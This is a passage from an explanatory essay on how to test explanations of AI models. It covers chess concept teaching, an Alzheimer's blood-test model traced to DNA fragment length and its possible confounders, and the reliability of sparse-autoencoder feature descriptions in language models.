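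Even passing that test wouldn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because a direction can separate preferred lines from inferior ones without causing AlphaZero's choice.

Schut and colleagues call their result only a proof of concept and want a larger study, but other researchers have described it more confidently. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) treats it as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites it as demonstrating that knowledge can pass from AI to people.

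### Testing whether a chess idea holds in new positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested explanations without teaching them to anyone. They asked language models to explain why one move was better than another and to write each idea as a short program that returns true or false for any position. A good idea should be true in positions that follow from the better move and false in those that follow from the worse one.

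A third group, called nearby negatives, contains positions that also follow from the better move, but in which the player later makes a mistake and loses the advantage. They look much like the good positions, so an idea that depends on an irrelevant detail is usually true in them as well. One explanation, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the first two groups but was also true of a nearby negative. An idea's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

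When asked directly, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% over 100 starting positions. Press and Golubev then had it propose general ideas and keep those that occurred more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing explanations from this collection raised its average to 29.6%. The approach also raised the scores of all seven other models, and in Go it raised Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%.

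Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two approaches without knowing which approach produced each one. They preferred the explanation with the higher score 60.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.8% to 71.5%, so they may have had almost no preference. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Even when strong players fully understand a chess explanation, their opinions seem to be a noisy way to judge it.

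Nearby negatives would also improve the test given to the grandmasters. The bishop puzzle already has one, which is the same position with Black's pawn on h7 instead of h6. A player who had only learned to expect spectacular sacrifices would give up the queen in both positions, while a player who understood the idea would do so only with the pawn on h6.

Press and Golubev don't claim that their ideas match how the chess program reaches its decisions. Human terms may poorly describe what some networks calculate in their deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may still contain those concepts in a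 form that the detection method missed.

### Teaching without a clear measure of success

The grandmaster study scored players by whether they agreed with AlphaZero. A separate chess program could also have evaluated their moves, since the rules determine who wins and a strong program can estimate how much each move helps or harms a player's chances. This would have shown whether the players had become better at these positions or only better at imitating AlphaZero.

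In many other fields, researchers can only measure whether people agree with the model or with past records, so people can pass the test by learning a mistake. Suppose researchers had taught doctors the 1990s rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was teachable and contradicted what the doctors believed, and learning it would have made them better at predicting which patients in the hospital records had died.

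## An Alzheimer's blood test whose explanation had no established expectation to meet

Medical data can contain patterns that doctors have no settled opinion about. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) is about Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in a blood sample. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found that Pleiades relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. Specialists did not know whether or how Alzheimer's affects these lengths, so they couldn't judge whether the lengths were a good basis for a diagnosis.

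Prima Mente, the neuroscience company that built Pleiades, is Goodfire's customer, and staff of both companies wrote the study. Goodfire advertises its services with this work in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. According to that page, Prima Mente needed to narrow down its possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) to move towards approval by the FDA, the American drug regulator. Both companies therefore gain if the result looks strong.

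### Tracing a diagnosis to fragment length

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, mostly in short fragments. Each fragment has a sequence, a length measured in base pairs, and a pattern of chemical tags, called methylation, that helps control which genes are active. Methylation differs between cell types, so it can indicate which type of cell a fragment came from.

Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each standing for one DNA letter or one methyl tag. It then added a classifier for Alzheimer's, trained on DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex. Prima Mente kept only the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of numbers. The classifier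 combines the lists within each region, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

Goodfire first trained small models, called probes, to predict a fragment's properties from those numbers. The probes predicted length and methylation accurately, and position in the genome less accurately. This showed that the information was available to the classifier, but did not establish whether the classifier used it.

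Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and scored each of its features by how strongly it affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

The features correlate with length, but they may also respond to methylation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that responds partly to methylation could still correlate closely with length. Researchers could separate the two effects by trimming fragments on a computer, keeping the share of methylated sites the same, and running Pleiades on the trimmed fragments.

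Goodfire also plotted Pleiades's lists of numbers in three dimensions, where the fragments formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length. The team looked for lengths at which the curve bent unusually and singled out 167 base pairs. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains this length as about 147 base pairs wrapped around a core of proteins, plus about 20 more that a further protein protects from the enzymes that cut DNA. But Goodfire describes 167 as the point of least curvature in one place and as a peak in another. It is also the most common length in blood plasma, so Pleiades might treat it differently just because it processed so many fragments of that length.

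### A simple model and a second group of people

Goodfire next tested whether fragment length could predict Alzheimer's without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions, the team calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the protein core, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. They then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. If one region's fragments average 160 base pairs and another's average 170, only their order counts, and shortening every fragment by five base pairs would not change that order.

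The team drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the eleven variables that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. They then used a logistic regression on these variables to classify 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate Oxford study of memory and ageing. The two groups differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease, and possibly in how staff had collected and sequenced the blood.

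Goodfire built comparison models in the same way from other information. Its results for the 25 people, which it reports as AUROC, another name for AUC, were:

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
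| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Testing on a second group is very important here because, with 2,478 variables and 81 people, many variables will separate the patients from the others by luck. Even if none were connected with the disease, a conventional 5% significance test would pick out about 124 of them. Resampling gives only limited protection, because a lucky difference among the 81 people tends to reappear in samples drawn from the same 81. Such a difference would not usually carry over to 25 new people, and the interval for fragment length does lie above 0.5.

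It lies only just above, though. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 of those pairs and lower the AUC by 0.08. Goodfire says that fragment length generalises better than the biomarkers in earlier research, but the interval for fragment length overlaps widely with those for methylation and cell type. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is even smaller relative to the uncertainty. Goodfire acknowledges that its intervals are wide and its samples small.

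The simple model scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data, about the same as guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that had learned a quirk of how one laboratory handled its Alzheimer's samples would probably also score about 0.5. Adding some Alzheimer's patients to the Parkinson's dataset would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then detected Alzheimer's but not Parkinson's, differences between the datasets would be an unlikely reason for the low Parkinson's score.

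The simple model shows that fragment length carried some information about these people. That could be true even if Pleiades used something else, so the simple model doesn't confirm Goodfire's explanation of Pleiades either. Comparing the two models' predictions person by person would be more informative, particularly where both were wrong.

### What specialists knew about fragment length

Researchers had already looked at fragment patterns in Alzheimer's, though Goodfire says that nobody had applied them to the disease systematically. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of DNA in their blood, but the patients had less at two of the usual fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* also mentions differences in fragmentation,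 perhaps from the same study.

Another comparison, in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found no significant difference in median fragment length between 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165 base pairs; p = 0.451). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the simple model uses only the ranking of regions within each person and could work even if patients and controls had identical median lengths. For the same reason, the exploratory finding of fewer fragments at 166 base pairs supports Goodfire's result only loosely.

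Specialists had firmer expectations about cancer, where tumour fragments are generally shorter than the rest. That made a link between fragment length and another disease believable, but specialists couldn't infer from it which regions should change in Alzheimer's or in which direction. Goodfire found that several of the chosen regions lie near genes with a known or plausible connection to the disease. This is weak support, since the team looked for the connection after choosing the regions, and Prima Mente had already limited the search to cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.

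Fragment lengths also vary for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, reported differences between 48 people with a recent stroke and 20 healthy people. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a dataset covering 1,446 people, shows that fragment lengths change with age. The Oxford group was well matched for age, so age is unlikely to explain the original signal. Age could still have affected the test if the patients and controls among the 25 people differed in age.

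### How sample handling could produce the same signal

Differences in how staff handled the blood could be mistaken for effects of the disease. Liu and colleagues list many factors that change DNA fragment lengths, including the type of collection tube, freezing and thawing, and the chemistry used to prepare DNA for sequencing. Delay is a particular problem with EDTA tubes, which contain a chemical that prevents clotting, because white blood cells add their own DNA to the sample if the blood is left in the tube too long.

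Even a recent meal can affect fragment lengths. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose and the share of long ones fell half an hour after eating, and the opposite happened two hours after the meal. If a memory clinic saw patients after breakfast while healthy volunteers came in fasting, a model might learn to detect whether someone had eaten recently instead of whether they had Alzheimer's.

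Goodfire ranked the regions, which removes any effect that shifts all of them equally. But ranking wouldn't remove the effect of delay if white blood cells pack some regions of their DNA differently from other cells, because the extra DNA would then change the lengths more in some regions than in others. Several of Goodfire's eleven variables come from regions characteristic of immune cells.

The test on OPTIMA makes some of these explanations less likely, because a model that relied on a quirk of the first study would have failed on the second. It doesn't rule out a difference common to both studies, such as blood from clinics sitting longer than blood from volunteers.

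Laboratories could check this by taking several tubes of blood from the same people, processing them after different delays and running the simple model on all of them. A person's disease doesn't change between tubes, so any large change in the score would come from handling. This check resembles the exchange of markers between X-rays in the COVID-19 study. It requires no theory of how Alzheimer's affects DNA, but someone must first suspect that delay matters.

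Goodfire and Prima Mente said in January that validation in larger groups was under way. No independent team appears to have repeated the result yet. Many such findings stall at this stage. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, notes that the number of biomarkers discovered by computer is growing rapidly, but few have reached regulatory authorisation and routine use. *Liquid Biopsy Biomarkers in Endometrial Cancer* warns that blood-test models trained on small groups often fit chance patterns in the data and transfer poorly between laboratories.

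Getting the same AUC in a larger group would still not show that the test is useful. Liu and colleagues ask for error rates at a realistic frequency of disease. If a test correctly classifies 70% of people with Alzheimer's and 70% of people without it, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.78 allows, then 70% of its positive results are correct when half the people tested have the disease, as in the Oxford group. When one person in ten has it, 1,000 tests produce 70 true positives and 270 false ones, so only about 21% of the positive results are correct.

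### Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough

Suppose larger studies confirmed that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's accurately, and further tests confirmed that it does so from fragment length. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (June 2026) that we still couldn't conclude that the disease changes how DNA breaks, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation.

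They write the situation as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*, with g* = E(h*)

Here f is the real phenomenon, h* is the trained model and g* is the explanation that a method E produces from the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. A reliability check compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, such as who has Alzheimer's, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither check uses the phenomenon's structure, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms, so neither can show whether the model shares that structure. They support this argument with three cases.

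The first is a confounder that stops predicting the label in data from other sources, such as the laterality markers the COVID-19 models relied on. Accuracy drops on that data, which shows that something is wrong.

In the second case, the confounder is present in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin's example is the position of patients' bodies in an X-ray, since shoulder position was related to the diagnosis in both of the COVID-19 study's datasets. If every sick patient lies one way and every healthy patient another, a model that detects disease in the lungs and a model that detects posture will give the same answers and get the same test scores. Adding data from another hospital either breaks the pattern, which turns this into the first case, or preserves it, which leaves the two models indistinguishable by their scores.

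A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models. By assumption no such patient turns up, so researchers have to create or seek out the case. They can edit an image to add signs of disease without moving the shoulders, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. The first requires outside knowledge of what the disease looks like, and the second of where the pattern should break.

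For Pleiades, the equivalent would be blood from an Alzheimer's patient that staff had handled exactly like a volunteer's. Such a sample is easy to get once someone suspects that handling is the confounder. Editing an X-ray is harder, and if the confounder were something like lifelong diet, creating the right case might be impossible.

Some confounders that seem universal have exceptions. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study of more than 8,000 samples from patients with breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead detect microsatellite instability, a tumour feature that often occurs alongside those mutations. But some tumours have one without the other, and testing the model on those separately can reveal the shortcut. It is worth looking for such exceptions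 in existing data before concluding that only a new experiment can help.

The third case, the pair of perfect predictors mentioned earlier, has no confounders, and only one of the two models works the way the phenomenon does. Similarly, two calculators can give the same product for every pair of numbers even though one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up the answer in a table. A scientist who happened to have the right model would correctly believe its explanation, but Oh and Jin call that luck rather than knowledge, because the other model would have given her the same grounds for a false belief.

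This is convincing as an argument that accuracy and faithfulness don't settle the question, but less convincing as an argument that they provide no evidence. Many good medical tests are sometimes positive in healthy people, and a positive result still makes disease more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of the signals that could separate patients from controls comes from the disease, and that accurate models are three times as likely to use any one of those as any one of the others. The chance that an accurate model's signal comes from the disease is then 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%, instead of 10%.

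Nobody knows the real figures. Oh and Jin point to work by the philosopher Emily Sullivan suggesting that machine-learning models commonly track things by means quite unlike the real causes. If so, the increase might be small. Estimating it would require a record of how often explanations of accurate models have led to confirmed mechanisms, including the failed attempts.

### Three replies to the argument

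Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable process, even if no one understands the process. Durán applies this view to machine learning. On this view, a doctor could trust the results of a blood test that had proved reliable without knowing why fragment lengths change. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and reject it only for claims about mechanism.

Their concession matters for Pleiades because a biomarker only has to indicate a disease reliably, not cause it or even play a part in it. The title of Goodfire's study therefore needs less support than a claim about mechanism would, but 25 people are too few to provide even that. The reliabilist reply also applies only under conditions like those in which the test proved reliable. If the signal came from delays in processing the blood, the test could fail as soon as a hospital changed its tubes, and a hospital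 that knew the mechanism would have known of this risk.

Sullivan offers a different defence, comparing neural networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can teach people something despite being false in many details. For example, a physicist can learn about motion from a model of a frictionless surface. Sullivan argues that a network can give a how-possibly explanation, which identifies a possible cause without establishing how something actually happens.

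Oh and Jin agree that explanations of models can play this more modest role, but they argue that a description of a model becomes a serious hypothesis about the world only if it fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested experimentally. Fragment length qualifies because there is supporting evidence from cancer and laboratories can easily measure it. Goodfire similarly presents its work as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and says that its analysis can't distinguish disease biology from an artefact of data collection.

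But these conditions are easy to meet, because an experiment could test almost any variable in a blood sample. As with the antibiotic rationales, the explanation's value depends on whether it picks better hypotheses than a simpler method would. Goodfire could have calculated and compared all its measures of length, methylation and cell type from the blood data without examining Pleiades's internal workings. Liu and colleagues' review shows that some researchers were already considering fragment length. The analysis of Pleiades did change what Goodfire chose to examine, but a fair comparison would give another team the same data and no access to the model.

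The third reply is to build knowledge of causes into the model. If developers permit only models whose parts and connections match those of the phenomenon, a faithful explanation of the model will also describe the phenomenon. Oh and Jin respond that the developers have then supplied the structure themselves, and that the model matches the phenomenon only where it is constrained to. Developers could force a model to go from disease to cell death to fragment length, and it could still calculate each step in a way unrelated to real cells.

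Oh and Jin are right that the constraint needs support from outside the model, but people can still learn more from a constrained model than what they put in. An earthquake model that assumes stronger shaking never makes ground safer can still estimate from data how quickly the danger rises. Developers can also permit several causal structures and use the data to rule some of them out. More than one structure with identical predictions may remain, and choosing among those would take an experiment.

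### Hiding known findings to test the method

A method for finding unknown signals can first be tested on known ones. In controlled rediscovery, researchers withhold an established finding from the method and check whether the method finds it. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to photographs. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of DINOv3, a general image model, without labels describing what the pictures showed. Each autoencoder produced 16,384 features.

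The first test used everyday scenes in which people had outlined and named the objects. The team counted a type of object as recovered if some feature picked out its image patches with an average precision of at least 0.3. A basic sparse autoencoder recovered 26% of the types and the best version recovered 58%, compared with 8% for two older methods of breaking down the same activity.

The second test used images of fish. After training on 56,300 of them, the best version recovered seven of ten body parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin, in 4,600 others. Parts that covered more of the images were easier to recover, and rare parts were much harder.

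Both tests were easier than a real search because the team used the outlines to find the feature that best matched each object or body part. Someone looking for an unknown structure has no outlines and would have to decide which of 16,384 features to examine.

A third test dealt with that problem. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost the same, but experts can tell them apart by small differences in their wings. Using 24,800 images, Beattie and colleagues gave each feature a score for how well it separated a subspecies of one from its lookalike in the other:

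selectivity = 2 × | U / (n₁ × n₂) − 0.5 |

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of the first and second kind. If we pair every image of the first kind with every image of the second, U is the number of pairs in which the feature is more active in the image of the first kind. If that happens in 90 pairs out of 100, the selectivity is 2 × |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.8. Ten pairs out of 100 also gives 0.8, because the feature separates the two kinds equally well in the other direction. A score of 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

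The team did this for three pairs of lookalikes, and an expert on the butterflies examined the five highest-scoring features for each pair. For every pair, the top feature matched a trait that experts already used, either the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the five features matched known traits. One of the images that most strongly activated a feature turned out to have the wrong species label.

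This is good evidence that the method can point an expert to useful features using only the subspecies names. The evidence would be stronger if the expert, who co-authored the paper, had also judged randomly chosen features without knowing which ones were random, because someone who knows the traits well may see one in almost any highlighted part of a wing.

Success with known traits is only indirect evidence about unknown ones. Known traits are probably more visible, more common and easier to name, since people have already found them. The result for rare fish parts suggests that this could make a large difference. The test also counts any top feature that matches no known trait as a miss, whether the feature is meaningless or a real difference that no biologist has described. Beattie and colleagues say that their experiments validate the method and that finding something new remains future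 work.

Researchers could test Goodfire's method in a similar way. They could train a model to detect a cancer known to shorten DNA fragments, and ask a team that didn't know about this effect to trace the model's predictions. They could also train a second model on a false signal, created by leaving some of the blood in its tubes for longer before processing it. The team might well trace both models' predictions to fragment length, and would then need to handle the blood differently to find out which model had detected cancer.

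## Explaining a language model's internal features when the input can be any text

Features inside language models are hard to check because the input domain includes every text that anyone could write. Almost anyone can tell whether a text is about coffee, without the specialist knowledge needed to recognise a trait on a butterfly's wing. But a feature that seems to respond to coffee may respond to other things in texts that nobody has looked at, and it may ignore many texts about coffee.

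### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, x. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than the list has places. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its basic form:

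z = max(0, W x + b)
x̂ = D z + c

Here z lists the activity of every feature, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Korznikov and colleagues turned lists of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

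The autoencoder's loss does not measure whether features match human concepts. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for coffee and one for Japan, and a text about coffee in Tokyo gives x = (4, 3). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly from a coffee feature with direction (1, 0) and activity 4, plus a Japan feature with direction (0, 1) and activity 3. It can also rebuild it exactly from a single feature for Japanese coffee, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and activity 5. Training penalises total activity, so it favours the single feature, with a total of 5 rather than 7. The coffee feature then stays at zero on a text that is plainly about coffee, which researchers call feature absorption.

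Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each data point was a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 of them. Some directions were used far more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

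### How a second model describes and scores a feature

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect texts that activate it, often those that activate it most, and ask a second language model to describe what the texts have in common. A language model acting as a scorer then uses this description to predict the feature's activity in other texts.

The scorer can do this in several ways. In simulation, it predicts the strength of the activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In detection, it says whether each text activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for a detection score from the benchmark SAEBench:

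score = (1/M) × (number of texts m for which ŷₘ = yₘ)

where M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the scorer's prediction.

### Why a high score can mislead

Consider an invented feature with the description "coffee" and a collection of a million texts:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| About coffee | 4,000 | 6,000 |
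| Not about coffee | 8,000 | 982,000 |

The 1,000 texts that activate the feature most strongly are all about coffee. Another 11,000 activate it weakly, and 8,000 of those are about other things, such as breakfast or offices.

A feature is described as activating on texts about coffee. A test of this description uses five of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and five random ones. The description is right about the first five. It is wrong about 14,000 texts, or 1.4% of the collection, so the chance that it is right about all five random texts is 0.986⁵, or 93%. The description will probably get a perfect score, although only 40% of the texts about coffee activate the feature and only a third of the texts that activate it are about coffee.

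Testing more random texts would reveal the description's errors only slowly, since it would fail on an average of just 0.7 out of 50. Errors are much faster to find in texts about coffee, where the description fails 60% of the time, and in texts that activate the feature weakly, where it fails 73% of the time.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found errors of this kind in GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, then tested them on sentences chosen to expose both kinds of error. On average, 64% of the sentences that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but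 not to "Thursday".

The choice of texts can also change what a neuron seems to encode. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), an early study of a language model from 2018, found that a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons could appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. The study attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. A pattern that looks simple and convincing in one dataset may therefore not hold in other texts.

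A scorer could sometimes do well without reading any description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts that didn't activate a feature and 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. That rule required information about how many marks the inactive texts carried. A version without this information reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

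The language models may not have been counting marks, since one model's score stayed about the same when Chen removed the clue. In a separate test on ordinary passages, a scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with real activity when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them, so the descriptions do contain information about features. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret until we know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same test.

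A description can also be accurate for a feature that doesn't reflect anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders applied to language models with random weights can produce features with description scores close to those for trained models. The random models have learned nothing, so these features must reflect patterns in the text or the design of the model.

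Korznikov and colleagues instead used a normal language model and made part of the autoencoder random. These restricted autoencoders had a description score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some of them could still learn a good deal, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one.

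### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features respond to relevant texts. They didn't use descriptions of the features, so a vague description couldn't make a good feature look bad. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. They called the share of new texts that also activated the feature its sensitivity.

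The researchers began with 10,000 of the about one million features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. After they removed rare features and those that needed longer passages, 2,061 remained. Of these, 1,347 had description scores of at least 0.9. Most of those were also sensitive, but 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

Some generated texts might have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations. To check, people compared 102 texts with real examples without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine texts. The failures therefore came mostly from the features rather than from the quality of the texts.

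Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Absorption would explain this, since a larger autoencoder has more room for specific features like the one for Japanese coffee. The figures may overstate sensitivity in the largest autoencoders, because the filters removed 79% of their features, whose sensitivity is unknown.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also avoided written descriptions, but they tested whether a person can grasp what a feature responds to. The person sees five texts, four of which activate the feature about equally strongly, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and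 below 30% on one in seven.

The human results are good evidence that many features follow a pattern people can recognise, even when it is hard to put into words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features correlated with the human results at 0.85, so a language model can run the test on far more features than people could.

The test also shows how much a description based on the strongest examples can leave out. Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activity and lower for weak activity, though still well above chance. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so much more weakly than the others. A language model identified that text up to 51% of the time, so weak activity often has a different meaning from strong activity.

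### The coffee feature that responded to coffins

Predicting when a feature is active doesn't establish what it does. Researchers can investigate a feature's effects by steering, which means raising or lowering its activity while the language model writes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B using public autoencoders for all 32 of its layers.

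Some descriptions matched their features' behavior well. A feature in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers raised its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they lowered it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Features for regret, for phrases such as "would have" and for lists also responded to matching texts and changed the output as their descriptions implied.

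A feature in layer 29 had the description "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead. The feature evidently responds to the token "coff", whatever the word means. A feature described as being about Morocco similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals".

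The description "references to coffee" probably fit most of the examples it was based on, because "coff" is usually part of "coffee". The mistake showed only when someone thought of a word that shares the letters but not the meaning. Texts like this are called hard negatives, and choosing them requires some idea of what else the feature might respond to.

Descriptions can also be too similar to tell features apart. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to suit each description, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. The intended feature had the strongest response in only two of the five groups of phrases. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison".

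Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing examples and didn't measure how common such failures are. Their examples show that a description needs testing before anyone relies on it for safety, but they don't show that most descriptions are wrong.

In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for grading such evidence. Evidence is weak if it comes only from selected texts that activate the feature, and moderate if the description correctly predicts activation on unseen texts. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The first coffee feature in layer 18 meets much of the standard for stronger evidence, but its description doesn't clearly distinguish it from neighbouring features.

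Steering, or changing a model's internal activity, can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which it produced the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, removing a feature may have no effect because another part of the model performs the same function.

Features associated with an answer may have little influence on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

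Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a change directly:

predicted effect = Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the planned change to the model's internal activity and ∇F measures how much the output F responds to a small change in each number. If a change lowers one number by 2 and raises another by 1, and the output's sensitivity to them is 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted effect is −2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5. When the team removed single features, this method predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the features' activity varied with the output were right in 17% to 35%. Researchers can therefore identify features that matter to an output cheaply, then spend their time checking the descriptions of those.

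### Finding bad descriptions among 16,384 features

Automation is hard to avoid at this scale. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), experts took about 50 seconds to judge whether a feature's descriptions were adequate. At that speed, a person would need about 230 hours for an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven working years, for one with a million.

DECODE is a program that helps experts decide which features to inspect and why a description failed. Kim and colleagues used it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote descriptions of each feature, and the program showed where they agreed, along with scores for each description. The experts assigned features to five categories:

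| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to texts with nothing in common |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared pattern in spelling or form |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone |

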